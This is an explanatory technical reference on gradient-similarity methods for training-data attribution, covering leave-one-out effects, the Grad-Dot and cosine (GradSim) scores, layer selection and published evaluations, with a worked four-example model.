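# Gradient similarity as a measure of training-data influence

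## The question: what would change if a training example were removed

Gradient similarity methods estimate how much a single training example shaped a machine-learning model's behaviour. Each method takes two gradients, one for the training example and one for the behaviour under study, and scores the example by how closely the two align. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on, and trace a language model's output to the training documents that influenced it.

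The wider field, called training data attribution or influence analysis, is older than modern neural networks. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, it began with statisticians who worried about outliers in linear regression, where one bad data point can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. They removed the point, refit the line and compared the results. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) extended this approach to neural networks, asking how a model's predictions would change without a given training point.

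### Models, losses, gradients and queries

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight-line fit has two, and a large language model has billions. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. A language model's loss on a passage is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the words that came next.

Training a neural network is a search for parameters that make the loss small across all the training examples. The search uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats with the next batch. The length of each move depends on a setting called the learning rate. The process from the starting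 parameters to the finished model is called a training run, and a copy of the parameters saved along the way is called a checkpoint.

A batch's gradient is the sum or average of the gradients of its individual examples. Each of these per-example gradients is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to all the parameters. In ordinary training, an example affects the model through this gradient, so it is a natural place to look for the example's influence.

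The behaviour to be explained is called the query in the literature. It has to be a single number that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the model's output or loss on one test input. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that most work uses the loss, and they do the same in *Under the Influence*, their study of attribution in small language models.

"Influence on this prediction" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which number represents the prediction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fitted a simple linear classifier to small pictures of clothing and ranked the training examples by the exact effect that one training step on each would have on a test picture. Ranking by the effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking by the effect on the logit, the classifier's raw score for a class. Both effects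 were exact, so approximation error did not cause the difference.

### The leave-one-out effect

Write θ for the final parameters after training on all n examples, θ₋ᵢ for the final parameters after training again without example i, and q for the query. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

Δᵢ = q(θ₋ᵢ) − q(θ)

or, in words, the value without the example minus the value with it. Hammoudeh and Lowd subtract in this order, and so do Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on diffusion models.

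When the query is a loss, a positive effect means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example is helpful, while a negative effect means the example is harmful. When the query is an output, such as a predicted price, the sign doesn't show whether the example is helpful or harmful. A positive effect then means only that removing the example raises the predicted price.

The sign of the influence score causes much confusion in this literature. Koh and Liang's basic score measures the effect of giving an example slightly more weight in training, which is the reverse of removing it, so a helpful example has a negative score on the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues flip that sign to match removal. Deng and colleagues describe a positive score as evidence that an example reinforces the model's behaviour, but under their own subtraction this holds only if the query is something like a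 loss, which falls as the behaviour gets stronger. If the query is an output, a negative score indicates that the example supports it.

### Four examples and two parameters

A data set small enough to retrain by hand makes the definition concrete, and later sections return to it. All the numbers are this reference's own calculation. The model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies each by the matching entry of the input, so its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The loss on an example is half the squared difference between prediction and target, and training minimises the sum of the four losses. The examples are:

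- A, with input (3, 0) and target 4
- B, with input (3, 0) and target 2
- C, with input (0, 1) and target 2
- D, with input (0, 1) and target 0

A and B have the same input but different targets, so the model fits them best by predicting 3, halfway between the targets, which requires w₁ = 1. C and D also share an input but have different targets, and fitting them best requires w₂ = 1. The fitted weights are therefore (1, 1). The query is the prediction at the input (1, 1), which is w₁ + w₂ = 2.

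| Example removed | New fit | Query prediction | Leave-one-out effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (1, 1) | 2 | – |
| A | (2/3, 1) | 5/3 | −1/3 |
| B | (4/3, 1) | 7/3 | +1/3 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| D | (1, 2) | 3 | +1 |

Without A, the model can match B exactly. This requires 3w₁ = 2, so w₁ drops to 2/3 and the query's prediction falls by 1/3. Without C, the model matches D, so w₂ drops to 0 and the query's prediction falls by 1.

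Removing C has three times the effect of removing A, although the model misses both targets by exactly 1 and has the same loss on each. This is because their inputs differ. A and B have an input of 3, so any change in w₁ changes their predictions by three times as much, and w₁ only has to move by a third of a unit to fit whichever of them remains. C and D have an input of 1, so w₂ has to move by a full unit. To reproduce these effects, a score has to account for how strongly the remaining data constrain each parameter.

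The same removals also show that the sign of the effect depends on the query. Suppose the correct answer at (1, 1) is 3 and the query is the loss there. With all four examples, the loss is 1/2. Without C, the prediction falls to 1 and the loss rises to 2, an effect of +3/2, so C is helpful. If the correct answer were 1 instead, with the same data and model, removing C would lower the loss from 1/2 to 0, and C would count as harmful.

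The definition is limited because it covers removing only one example at a time. The separate effects of A and B cancel, but removing both leaves nothing in the data to determine w₁. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that, in practice, a group of related examples often has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

### Why nobody retrains once per example

Finding the leave-one-out effect of every example in a set of n takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each example removed. Koh and Liang called this "prohibitively slow" in 2017, when models were far smaller.

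Measuring the true effect of removing examples takes many training runs, even at a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a more scalable attribution method, tests the method's scores against the true effects of removing just 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT2-small, a language model from 2019. Each random seed needed one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example missing, and the experiment used 50 seeds to average out the noise in training, for a total of 2,550 runs. The retrained models can be reused for any number of queries, and the experiment used them for 487.

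Retraining once for each document is infeasible at the size of a current open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 32 billion parameters that took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation on 1,024 H100 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The pretraining data, the general text a model learns from first, contained 3.87 billion documents. One such run per document would cost about ten quadrillion dollars and occupy the same cluster for nearly 600 million years.

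Gradients take little computation by comparison. Software computes them by working backwards through the model's calculation, a method called reverse-mode differentiation or, in machine learning, backpropagation. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the gradient of a single number, such as a loss, takes less than six times as many operations as computing the number itself, and typically two or three times as many. This holds for any number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. The method needs extra memory, since the software must store or recompute the intermediate values.

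So an analyst can replace n + 1 training runs with n + 1 gradients, one for the query and one for each training example. For a model trained on about one pass through its pretraining data, such as Olmo 3, computing these gradients takes on the order of one more pretraining run instead of billions. Even this is often too much compute. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) but scored samples of about five million sentences. They also compressed the gradients, each of which would otherwise contain one number for every model parameter.

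Removing an example from training removes its gradient from every step that used it. At the finished model, the example's gradient gives the direction in which one more step on it would move the parameters, and the query's gradient gives the directions of movement that would raise or lower the query. Comparing the two gradients should therefore indicate whether training on the example matters to the query.

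But that is a different experiment from the one in the definition. Li and colleagues describe every influence measure by three choices: the behaviour measured, the change made to the training data or objective, and the training that follows. The leave-one-out effect is measured by removing an example and retraining. On their account, gradient similarity corresponds to giving an example extra weight and taking a single training step. A gradient score can therefore accurately measure the effect of that step and still be a poor guide to the effect of removal. Experiments are needed to determine how often the two agree.

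### Three levels of access

The questions an analyst can ask also depend on what the developer has released. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations.

An analyst who has the training algorithm can rerun it on any subset of the data. They can therefore answer the leave-one-out question literally, by training without an example to measure how much it contributed. Strictly, the result describes how the algorithm responds to different data, since every rerun produces a new model.

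An analyst who has checkpoints and learning rates but cannot rerun the training can trace an example's effect through the original training run. TracIn does this by adding up gradient comparisons over checkpoints. Developers seldom publish this much, but the release described in *OLMo* (2024), a forerunner of Olmo 3, includes more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for looking up which data the model saw at each step.

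An analyst who has only the finished model cannot find out what each example contributed during training. Wei and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity instead, meaning how much the model's behaviour would differ if training continued from this point with the example rather than without it. The simplest gradient scores need only this level of access, as do influence functions, which add a correction for the curvature of the loss. Wei and colleagues argue that both are better understood as approximations to this further training than to retraining from scratch.

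Olmo 3 comes with its data, code and checkpoints, so in principle anyone may retrain it, but each run would cost a few million dollars. Someone without that money is as unable to retrain the model as someone who lacks the code. Wei and colleagues count an algorithm that is too expensive to rerun as a case of having only the final model.

They also assume, at all three levels, that the analyst has the training data. Their leading example of final-model access is the open-weight model, which anyone can download, but Ettinger and colleagues point out that many such models are released without their pretraining data. An analyst can still compute gradients for candidate texts and rank them against a query, but a high score does not prove that the model trained on that text.

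## The gradient inner product: how one training step on an example moves the query

To compute the simplest gradient score, multiply each entry of the query's gradient by the matching entry of the example's loss gradient, then add up the products. The result is the inner product of the two gradients, which researchers call Grad-Dot:

Grad-Dot(i) = ∇q(θ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the parameters. The score is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. Longer gradients make positive and negative scores larger in magnitude.

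### One step with the example, and one without

Suppose training continues from the finished model for one step, on example i alone, with learning rate η. The step subtracts η∇ℓᵢ from the parameters. If the step is small, the query changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

q(θ − η∇ℓᵢ) − q(θ) ≈ −η ∇q · ∇ℓᵢ

A training step on the example changes the query by minus the learning rate times Grad-Dot. If the query is the loss on a test input, a positive Grad-Dot means a step on the example would lower that loss.

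The minus sign disappears when we remove an example instead of training on it. One step on the whole training set subtracts η times the sum of all the per-example gradients. One step on everything except example i leaves out one term, so the resulting parameters differ by exactly η∇ℓᵢ. The query's value without the example minus its value with it is therefore about +η times Grad-Dot. The leave-one-out effect is subtracted in the same order, so it should have the same sign as Grad-Dot if one step approximates retraining reasonably well.

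Wei and colleagues reach the same product by treating further training as a minimisation problem. They replace the training loss with its first-order expansion at the final parameters. This linear function has no minimum, so they add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance moved. The best move is then −1/λ times the gradient of the training loss, and leaving out example i changes the query by Grad-Dot divided by λ. A larger λ has the same effect as a smaller learning rate. They don't need to assume that training had converged, because any movement due to the other examples is the same with or without example i and cancels. The movement must be small, however, and the approximation becomes less accurate as further training goes on.

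The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over recent steps and divides each entry by its typical recent size. Under Adam, a step on an example moves the parameters in a different direction from the example's gradient. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* by replacing the example's gradient with the direction of Adam's update. They report a correlation above 0.99 between the corrected scores and the examples' true contributions. For the uncorrected product, they report about 0.74 in one place and about 0.11 in another, so it's hard to tell how much accuracy the plain version loses.

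### Scoring the four examples

In the small data set from the previous section, the fitted weights are (1, 1). The query is the prediction w₁ + w₂, so its gradient is (1, 1). The gradient of an example's loss is its prediction minus its target, multiplied by its input. For A this is (3 − 4) × (3, 0) = (−3, 0). The fourth column below gives the change in the query after one step at learning rate 0.05 on the other three examples.

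| Example | Loss gradient | Grad-Dot | One step without it | Leave-one-out effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (−3, 0) | −3 | −0.15 | −1/3 |
| B | (3, 0) | +3 | +0.15 | +1/3 |
| C | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.05 | −1 |
| D | (0, 1) | +1 | +0.05 | +1 |

Grad-Dot gives every example's influence the correct sign but ranks the examples in the wrong order of importance. Its score for A is three times its score for C, but removing C and retraining has three times the effect of removing A.

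The score is exactly right about a single step, though. The four gradients cancel at the fitted weights, so a step on all four examples leaves the weights unchanged. A step without A takes w₁ from 1 to 0.85, and the prediction falls by 0.15. A step without C takes w₂ from 1 to 0.95, and the prediction falls by 0.05. Both changes match the scores exactly because this query is a linear function of the weights. A curved query introduces a small error. If the correct answer at (1, 1) is 3 and the query is the loss there, Grad-Dot predicts that a step without A will raise the loss by 0.15, but the actual rise is 0.161.

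The order reverses because A's input of 3 makes its gradient three times as long as C's, so the first step without A moves the query three times as far. But w₁ has only a third of a unit to fall before the model fits B. Grad-Dot reflects the longer gradient but not how soon the movement would stop, which depends on the curvature of the loss. If training continues at the same learning rate, the effect of leaving out C overtakes that of leaving out A at the eighth step.

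For some purposes, such as choosing which examples to use in each training step, Grad-Dot only needs to predict the effect of the next step. In *dattri-LLM*, a paper presenting a software library for attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on general instructions to make it better at summarising conversations. At every step, they computed Grad-Dot between each example in the batch and a held-out set of summaries, and dropped the lower-scoring half before updating the model. The resulting models predicted the summaries better than a model trained on every example.

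### How a change at one input carries over to another

Gradient inner products also arose outside attribution, in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using training maps that were themselves badly aligned. The network's alignments had a median error of 3.5 pixels, compared with 18 for the alignments it had learned from. They proposed that the network averages the errors in the labels of similar images. To test this, they had to define similarity between images for the network rather than for a person.

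Their definition uses a small change to the parameters. To change the output f(x) by a small amount ε, the shortest sufficient move is along the output's gradient, ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². This move also changes the output on any other input x′, by ε times

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If k is near 1, the network can hardly change its output on x without making the same change on x′. Comparing the two outputs would be less informative, because a network can produce the same output for different reasons.

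In the small data set, changing the prediction at A's input by 1 changes the query's prediction by 1/3, while changing the prediction at C's input by 1 changes it by 1. The leave-one-out effects have the same sizes because removing either example shifts the prediction at its own input by exactly 1, which isn't guaranteed in larger data sets. The measure isn't symmetric, because changing the query's prediction by 1 changes the prediction at A's input by 3/2. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also define two symmetric versions, the plain inner product of the output gradients and their cosine.

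They use gradients of the output rather than the loss because a similarity based on the loss depends on the training objective as well as the network. Noisy labels make this worse. By the end of training, each example's remaining loss gradient comes largely from label noise that the network could not fit, and it points in a random direction. A and B are a small example of this problem. They have the same input, so the model always gives them the same prediction, and their output gradients are identical. But their loss gradients are exactly opposite, because one target is above the prediction and the other is below it.

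This is a good argument about which inputs a network treats alike, but attribution needs the information that it throws away. Removing A lowers the query's prediction and removing B raises it, and only the targets distinguish them. The chain rule shows how the two kinds of gradient fit together. For a model with one output, the loss gradient equals the output gradient times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so when the query is the output on input x,

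Grad-Dot(i) = (∂ℓᵢ/∂f) × ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

The last part is the inner-product similarity of Charpiat and colleagues. The factor in front measures how strongly the example pushes the model's output for that example. For A, the product is −1 × 3. An example the model fits exactly has a factor of zero, so Grad-Dot gives it no influence, even if the model fits it only because it was in the training data.

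The inner product of output gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced it to describe how a network's outputs change during gradient descent. The matrix of its values for every pair of training inputs converts the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs into the changes in the outputs, as *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) explains. This is the one-step calculation above, carried out for all examples at once. The kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but it varies in a network of ordinary width. Grad-Dot at the final parameters therefore measures similarity at the end of training, which may differ from the similarity when the model trained on the example.

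With several outputs, the kernel becomes a matrix for each pair of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 outputs at every position, so the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Using the loss gradient avoids this problem because the loss is a single number.

### Inside a linear layer

Most of the parameters in a language model belong to linear layers, and the inner product takes a simple form there. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a, the activations from the layer before, by a matrix of weights W to produce z = Wa. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Backpropagation computes this vector anyway, and researchers usually call it the error. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight in row j and column k is δⱼaₖ, so the layer's whole gradient is the outer product of δ and a, a table of every entry of one times every entry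 of the other. For two examples, the inner product of these tables is

(δ · δ′) × (a · a′)

or error similarity times activation similarity. The layer contributes a large score only if both factors are large. Two inputs can produce nearly the same activations and still score zero, if training on one would push the layer's output at right angles to the push from the other.

The four-example model is a single linear layer. A and C both have an error of −1, and the query has an error of 1 because it is the output itself, so the error similarity is −1 for both examples. Their scores differ only because the activation similarity is 3 for A and 1 for C.

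The factorised form also saves memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has about 16.8 million entries, whereas δ and a together have 8,192. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this to score examples during training. It multiplies the two inner products, a technique it calls the "ghost dot-product" because the full gradients never exist in memory.

A language model applies the same weights at every token of a passage, so a passage's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. Liu and colleagues write out the consequence for two passages, with t running over the tokens of one and s over the tokens of the other:

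Σₜ Σₛ (δₜ · δ′ₛ) × (aₜ · a′ₛ)

The score sums positive and negative terms for every pair of training and query tokens in each layer, so it can hide which tokens matter. Two passages of 512 tokens have 262,144 such pairs per layer. The number of pairs also limits the efficiency of this pairwise method. Liu and colleagues find that building the full gradients is more efficient for long passages, or for comparing many passages with one another, and their library chooses between the two methods layer by layer.

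At the final layer, the error at a token is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the word that came next. Suppose a model reads the same words in two passages and expects "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1. If both passages continue with "Paris", the error similarity is 0.02. If one continues with "Paris" and the other with "Lyon", it is −0.18. If both continue with "Lyon", it is 1.62. The activations are the same in all three cases, so the final layer adds 81 times as much to the gradient inner product when both passages continue with "Lyon" as when both continue with "Paris".

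### Which layers to compare

An inner product is a sum over entries, so the Grad-Dot score for a whole network is the sum of its layers' scores. Analysts often compute the scores for only some layers to save time and memory. The partial score estimates the effect of a step that updates only those layers. The full sum is the right score for predicting the effect of a small step of plain gradient descent on the whole model, and in general no subset improves on it. A subset may predict the effect of retraining better than the full sum does.

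Gradient similarity also measures different things at different layers. The word-embedding layer, the first in a language model, holds a separate vector of weights for each word. Its input amounts to a list of zeros with a 1 at the current word, so activation similarity is 1 for the same word and 0 for different words, and only words that occur in both passages contribute. At the last layer, the activations summarise the whole preceding text, but the errors concern only the possible outputs, and a classifier may have just two.

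When Yeh, Taly and colleagues wrote *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), most methods for large networks used only the last layer. They argued that this was a poor choice because of what they called the cancellation effect. When nearly every example uses the same weights, the individual gradients are large but conflict, so their sum is small. The weights then barely move during training, yet every example gets a large score. In a small news classifier, they found that the 102 bias terms, which are constants added to the neurons' inputs, received slightly more gradient in total than all of the weights but moved only about a sixth as far.

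To compare layers, they computed TracIn scores for each layer, summed over checkpoints. They then removed the training examples that a layer's scores ranked as most supportive of a test prediction, retrained, and measured the change in the model's output for the correct class. They repeated this with the examples ranked as most opposed. If the scores are good, the output should fall clearly in the first test and rise clearly in the second.

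| Layer of the news classifier | Average cosine between two examples' gradients | Change after removing supporters | Change after removing opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Gradients from different examples are more alike in the later layers, and scores from those layers identify influential examples poorly. Removing the examples that the last layer's scores marked as opponents lowered the output instead of raising it. Scores from the first layer alone work slightly better than scores from all layers together when supporters are removed, but no better when opponents are removed.

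Yeh and colleagues then tested BERT, an early transformer language model, fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments. For each of 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training comments and retrained ten times at each number. Removing supporters chosen using last-layer scores lowered the output for the correct class by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.100 for those chosen using word-embedding scores. Removing opponents raised it by 0.023 and 0.149 respectively. On MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, removing supporters chosen using last-layer scores had no useful effect (+0.006), while a version of the embedding score that keeps only the ten strongest words per text gave a change of −0.198. With RoBERTa, a later model, the embedding scores still had larger effects than the last-layer scores on toxic comments,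 but these shrank to −0.030 for supporters and +0.033 for opponents.

A score built on shared words does more than match words because it includes the error factor. Backpropagation carries this factor down through all the later layers, and it depends on how the sentence uses the word. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained "not". The word contributed 0.34 to the score between two pairs that used it to say that someone didn't like something, and −0.05 between one of these and a pair with "not only". A control score that replaced the network's similarity with ordinary word overlap did better than the last layer on toxic comments but much worse than the embedding layer, and on MNLI it had almost no effect.

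These experiments show that the first layer works better than the last for classifiers of this kind. The BERT experiments did not include a comparison with the full gradient. Yeh and colleagues also caution that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, challenged both the result and its explanation. They put wrong labels into eight language-understanding data sets and fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa to Mistral 7B. For each group of layers, they removed the 30 per cent of examples that scored lowest on that group's gradients, retrained, and measured accuracy. The embedding layer did have the least cancellation, but across groups of layers, cancellation correlated little or not at all with accuracy after filtering (between −0.3 and 0.3). For the plain inner product, the embedding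 layer worked best in RoBERTa and the first eight attention layers worked best in Mistral. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, no layer's scores beat removing examples at random.

Unlike Yeh and colleagues' test, theirs looks for training examples that are bad for a whole validation set, so the result depends on how the analyst combines scores from many queries as well as on the layer. With averaged scores, Mistral's last layer ranked twelfth among the methods and layers. With voting, where each validation example's votes go to the training examples with the lowest scores for it, the same layer tied for first.

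Each layer contains several weight matrices with different functions, so gradients can also be compared at a finer scale. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, divided a version of OLMo with 1.2 billion parameters into 113 components, nearly all of them single weight matrices. They took 988 question-and-answer pairs from the model's fine-tuning data and had another model paraphrase them. They then used the cosine similarity between gradients to identify each paraphrase's original among five candidates with similar wording. Using the full gradient, they identified the original 99.3 per cent of the time. The embedding layer's gradient was equally accurate, and the average accuracy for matrices in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, was within a fraction of a percentage point of that.

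In a harder version of the test, Hinterleitner and colleagues let the model write its own answer to each paraphrased question and again looked for the original pair. The full gradient's accuracy fell to 21.8 per cent. Guessing gives 20 per cent, and with 988 trials the difference could easily be chance. Feed-forward matrices reached 23.5 to 25.6 per cent on average, and the attention mechanism's value matrices 19.8 per cent. A search that at each step added the one component that helped most found a small subset with about 36 per cent accuracy.

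That is a large gain over the full gradient, but some of it may be luck, because the search chose components by their accuracy on the same examples used to measure the 36 per cent. The test also involves no retraining. A paraphrase should move the model much as its original does, so failing to match the two would count against a score. But when the model writes a new answer, the content may be quite different, and the original pair may not be the training example that influenced it most. The low accuracy could therefore be due to the test as much as to the gradient.

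The search took little compute because the inner product of two full gradients is the sum of their components' inner products. Storing one full gradient takes 4.7 gigabytes, but Hinterleitner and colleagues only had to compute each component's inner products once and could then add them up for any subset. This took about four hours. Random projection, the usual way to compress gradients while roughly preserving their inner products, took more than 900 hours in their set-up. Projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly, and also its poor retrieval in the harder test.

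Recent studies also disagree about the middle of the network. Hinterleitner and colleagues found it the least useful part when the model wrote the answers. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) looked for layers whose gradients are strong but change little when the wording changes. They ended up with middle layers, 12 to 16 of the 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and 18 to 23 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. They then selected training data for five rewordings of the same target examples and measured how much the selections overlapped. In the LLaMA model, the overlap averaged 56 per cent with one middle layer, against 48 and 49 per cent for two methods that use all layers. Some of that stability is expected, since they picked the layer for being stable. But models trained on the selected data also did slightly better on average, so the stability did not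 come from discarding the information that made the scores useful.

In a second version of their fine-tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues ranked the batch separately for each layer instead of choosing one layer, so an example could update some layers and not others. The model then predicted the target summaries better than when they ranked by the total score, whether they trained all the parameters or only small added matrices. Within one step, a layer's inner product estimates how updating that layer will affect the query, whereas in the total, a helpful update to one layer can mask a harmful update to another.

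## Dividing by gradient length: cosine similarity and what it discards

Grad-Dot scores A three times as high as C because A's gradient is three times as long. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients removes this advantage. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, known as GradSim:

GradSim(i) = ∇q(θ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ) / (‖∇q(θ)‖ ‖∇ℓᵢ(θ)‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1, when the gradients point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. It always has the same sign as Grad-Dot. In the small data set, the query's gradient is (1, 1), which has length √2, so A scores −3/(3√2) and C scores −1/√2, both about −0.707.

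| Example | Gradient length | Grad-Dot | GradSim | Leave-one-out effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | −3 | −0.707 | −1/3 |
| B | 3 | +3 | +0.707 | +1/3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −0.707 | −1 |
| D | 1 | +1 | +0.707 | +1 |

GradSim no longer puts A ahead of C, but it ties them, when removing C has three times the effect of removing A.

Papers also call this score Grad-Sim, Grad-Cos or, in Isonuma and Titov's *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), GradCos. The term "gradient similarity" is used even more loosely. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) applies the idea to raw gradients, to gradients scaled to length 1, and to gradients adjusted as Adam would adjust them. Readers have to check the formula to know whether a paper's "gradient similarity" includes division by gradient length.

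Only the training example's gradient length affects the ranking for a given query. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so dividing by its length rescales all the scores for that query equally. Dividing by the query's length matters only when an analyst compares or adds up scores from several queries. A sum of inner products gives the most weight to the queries with the longest gradients, while a sum of cosines weights all queries equally.

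### Why a few examples top so many lists

In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of its error and its activations, so the gradient's length is the product of their lengths. The error is large when the model gives the example's label a low probability. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a picture a 0.99 probability of being "cat". If the label is "cat", the final layer's error has length 0.014. If someone has mislabelled the picture as "dog", the error has length 1.4. The activations are the same either way, so the mislabelled picture's gradient in that layer is 99 times as long.

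A training gradient 99 times as long as another gets the higher Grad-Dot score whenever its cosine with the query exceeds 1/99, or about 0.01, even if the shorter gradient points in exactly the query's direction. A mislabelled or unusual example with a long gradient can therefore top the Grad-Dot list for many unrelated queries.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens with influence functions, which correct for curvature but still favor long gradients. For each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, they found the training image that most helped the prediction. Only 2,704 different training images came up, and the model gave these an average probability of 0.168. For a small network trained on photographs, the figures were 2,279 images and 0.431. Another model, which guessed the language of surnames, correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian.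 The most influential training names for this prediction included Tokovoi and Bakai, Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese.

In language models, gradient length also depends on text length. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses the cosine, and *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains this as a way to stop long answers from dominating. That explanation makes sense if the loss is summed over tokens. If the loss is averaged over tokens, short answers are more likely to have the larger gradients, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel in long answers. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate gradient rankings, follows LESS in using the cosine, to avoid overweighting examples with large gradients.

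### Three tests of whether the top example looks relevant

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 measures to find the best one for explaining a prediction by showing the user a similar training example. Nine of them use Euclidean distance, the cosine or the inner product to compare raw inputs, activations in the last hidden layer, or activations in all hidden layers. The other five compare loss gradients, using the model's prediction as the test input's label. These are Grad-Dot, GradSim, influence functions, a version of RelatIF (described below), and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian in influence functions with a related matrix computed from the model's predicted probabilities.

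They set three tests, which they regarded as minimal requirements:

- **Model randomisation.** Rank the training examples using the trained model, then again using a model with random parameters. The two rankings should be nearly uncorrelated, since otherwise the measure takes little account of what the model learned.
- **Identical class.** The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the test input.
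- **Identical subclass.** Before training, merge the original classes at random into two large ones. The top-ranked example should still come from the test input's original class, so a cat should match a cat even if the model only learned to separate two arbitrary groups. This test uses only inputs that the model classified correctly.

Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on logistic regression and neural networks, using six data sets of images, text and tables. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The success rates below are averages over data sets and models.

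| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradSim | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| RelatIF | passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Grad-Dot | passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Influence functions | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Last hidden layer, distance | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
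| Last hidden layer, inner product | failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| All hidden layers, cosine | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| All hidden layers, distance | failed | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| All hidden layers, inner product | failed | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Input, cosine | failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Input, distance | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Input, inner product | failed | 33.6% | 34.6% |

Measures that compare raw inputs automatically fail the first test because they never use the model. Measures that use all hidden layers also failed, because their rankings from trained and random models correlated at about 0.8 on handwritten digits.

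Hanawa and colleagues recommended GradSim after concluding that only it did well on all three tests. But the other two tests have no pass mark, and the 75.3 per cent is an average of very uneven results. With a small convolutional network, GradSim found the right subclass 97 per cent of the time for handwritten digits but only 43 per cent for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. The cosine of all hidden layers reached 50 per cent on the same photographs. When all ten top-ranked photographs had to match, GradSim succeeded 1 per cent of the time.

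Gradient length explains much of why the inner products did badly. Grad-Dot, influence functions and the Fisher kernel selected only the very few photographs with extremely long gradients. When Hanawa and colleagues replaced the inner product in the Fisher kernel with a cosine, its identical-class rate for the convolutional network rose from 20 to 93 per cent. The same change to influence functions raised their rate only from 10 to 12 per cent, so length can't have been their only problem.

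GradSim also has an advantage in the identical-class test. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, GradSim is the cosine of the two errors times the cosine of the two inputs. The error cosine is never negative for two examples with the same label, but it can be negative when the labels differ. GradSim therefore uses the training label, while measures based on inputs or hidden layers don't. Grad-Dot uses the label too, and with logistic regression it found the right class every time on the photographs and on both text data sets. With neural networks, its success rates on the photographs were only 71 and 26 per cent. In the subclass test, the error cosine alone did no better than chance.

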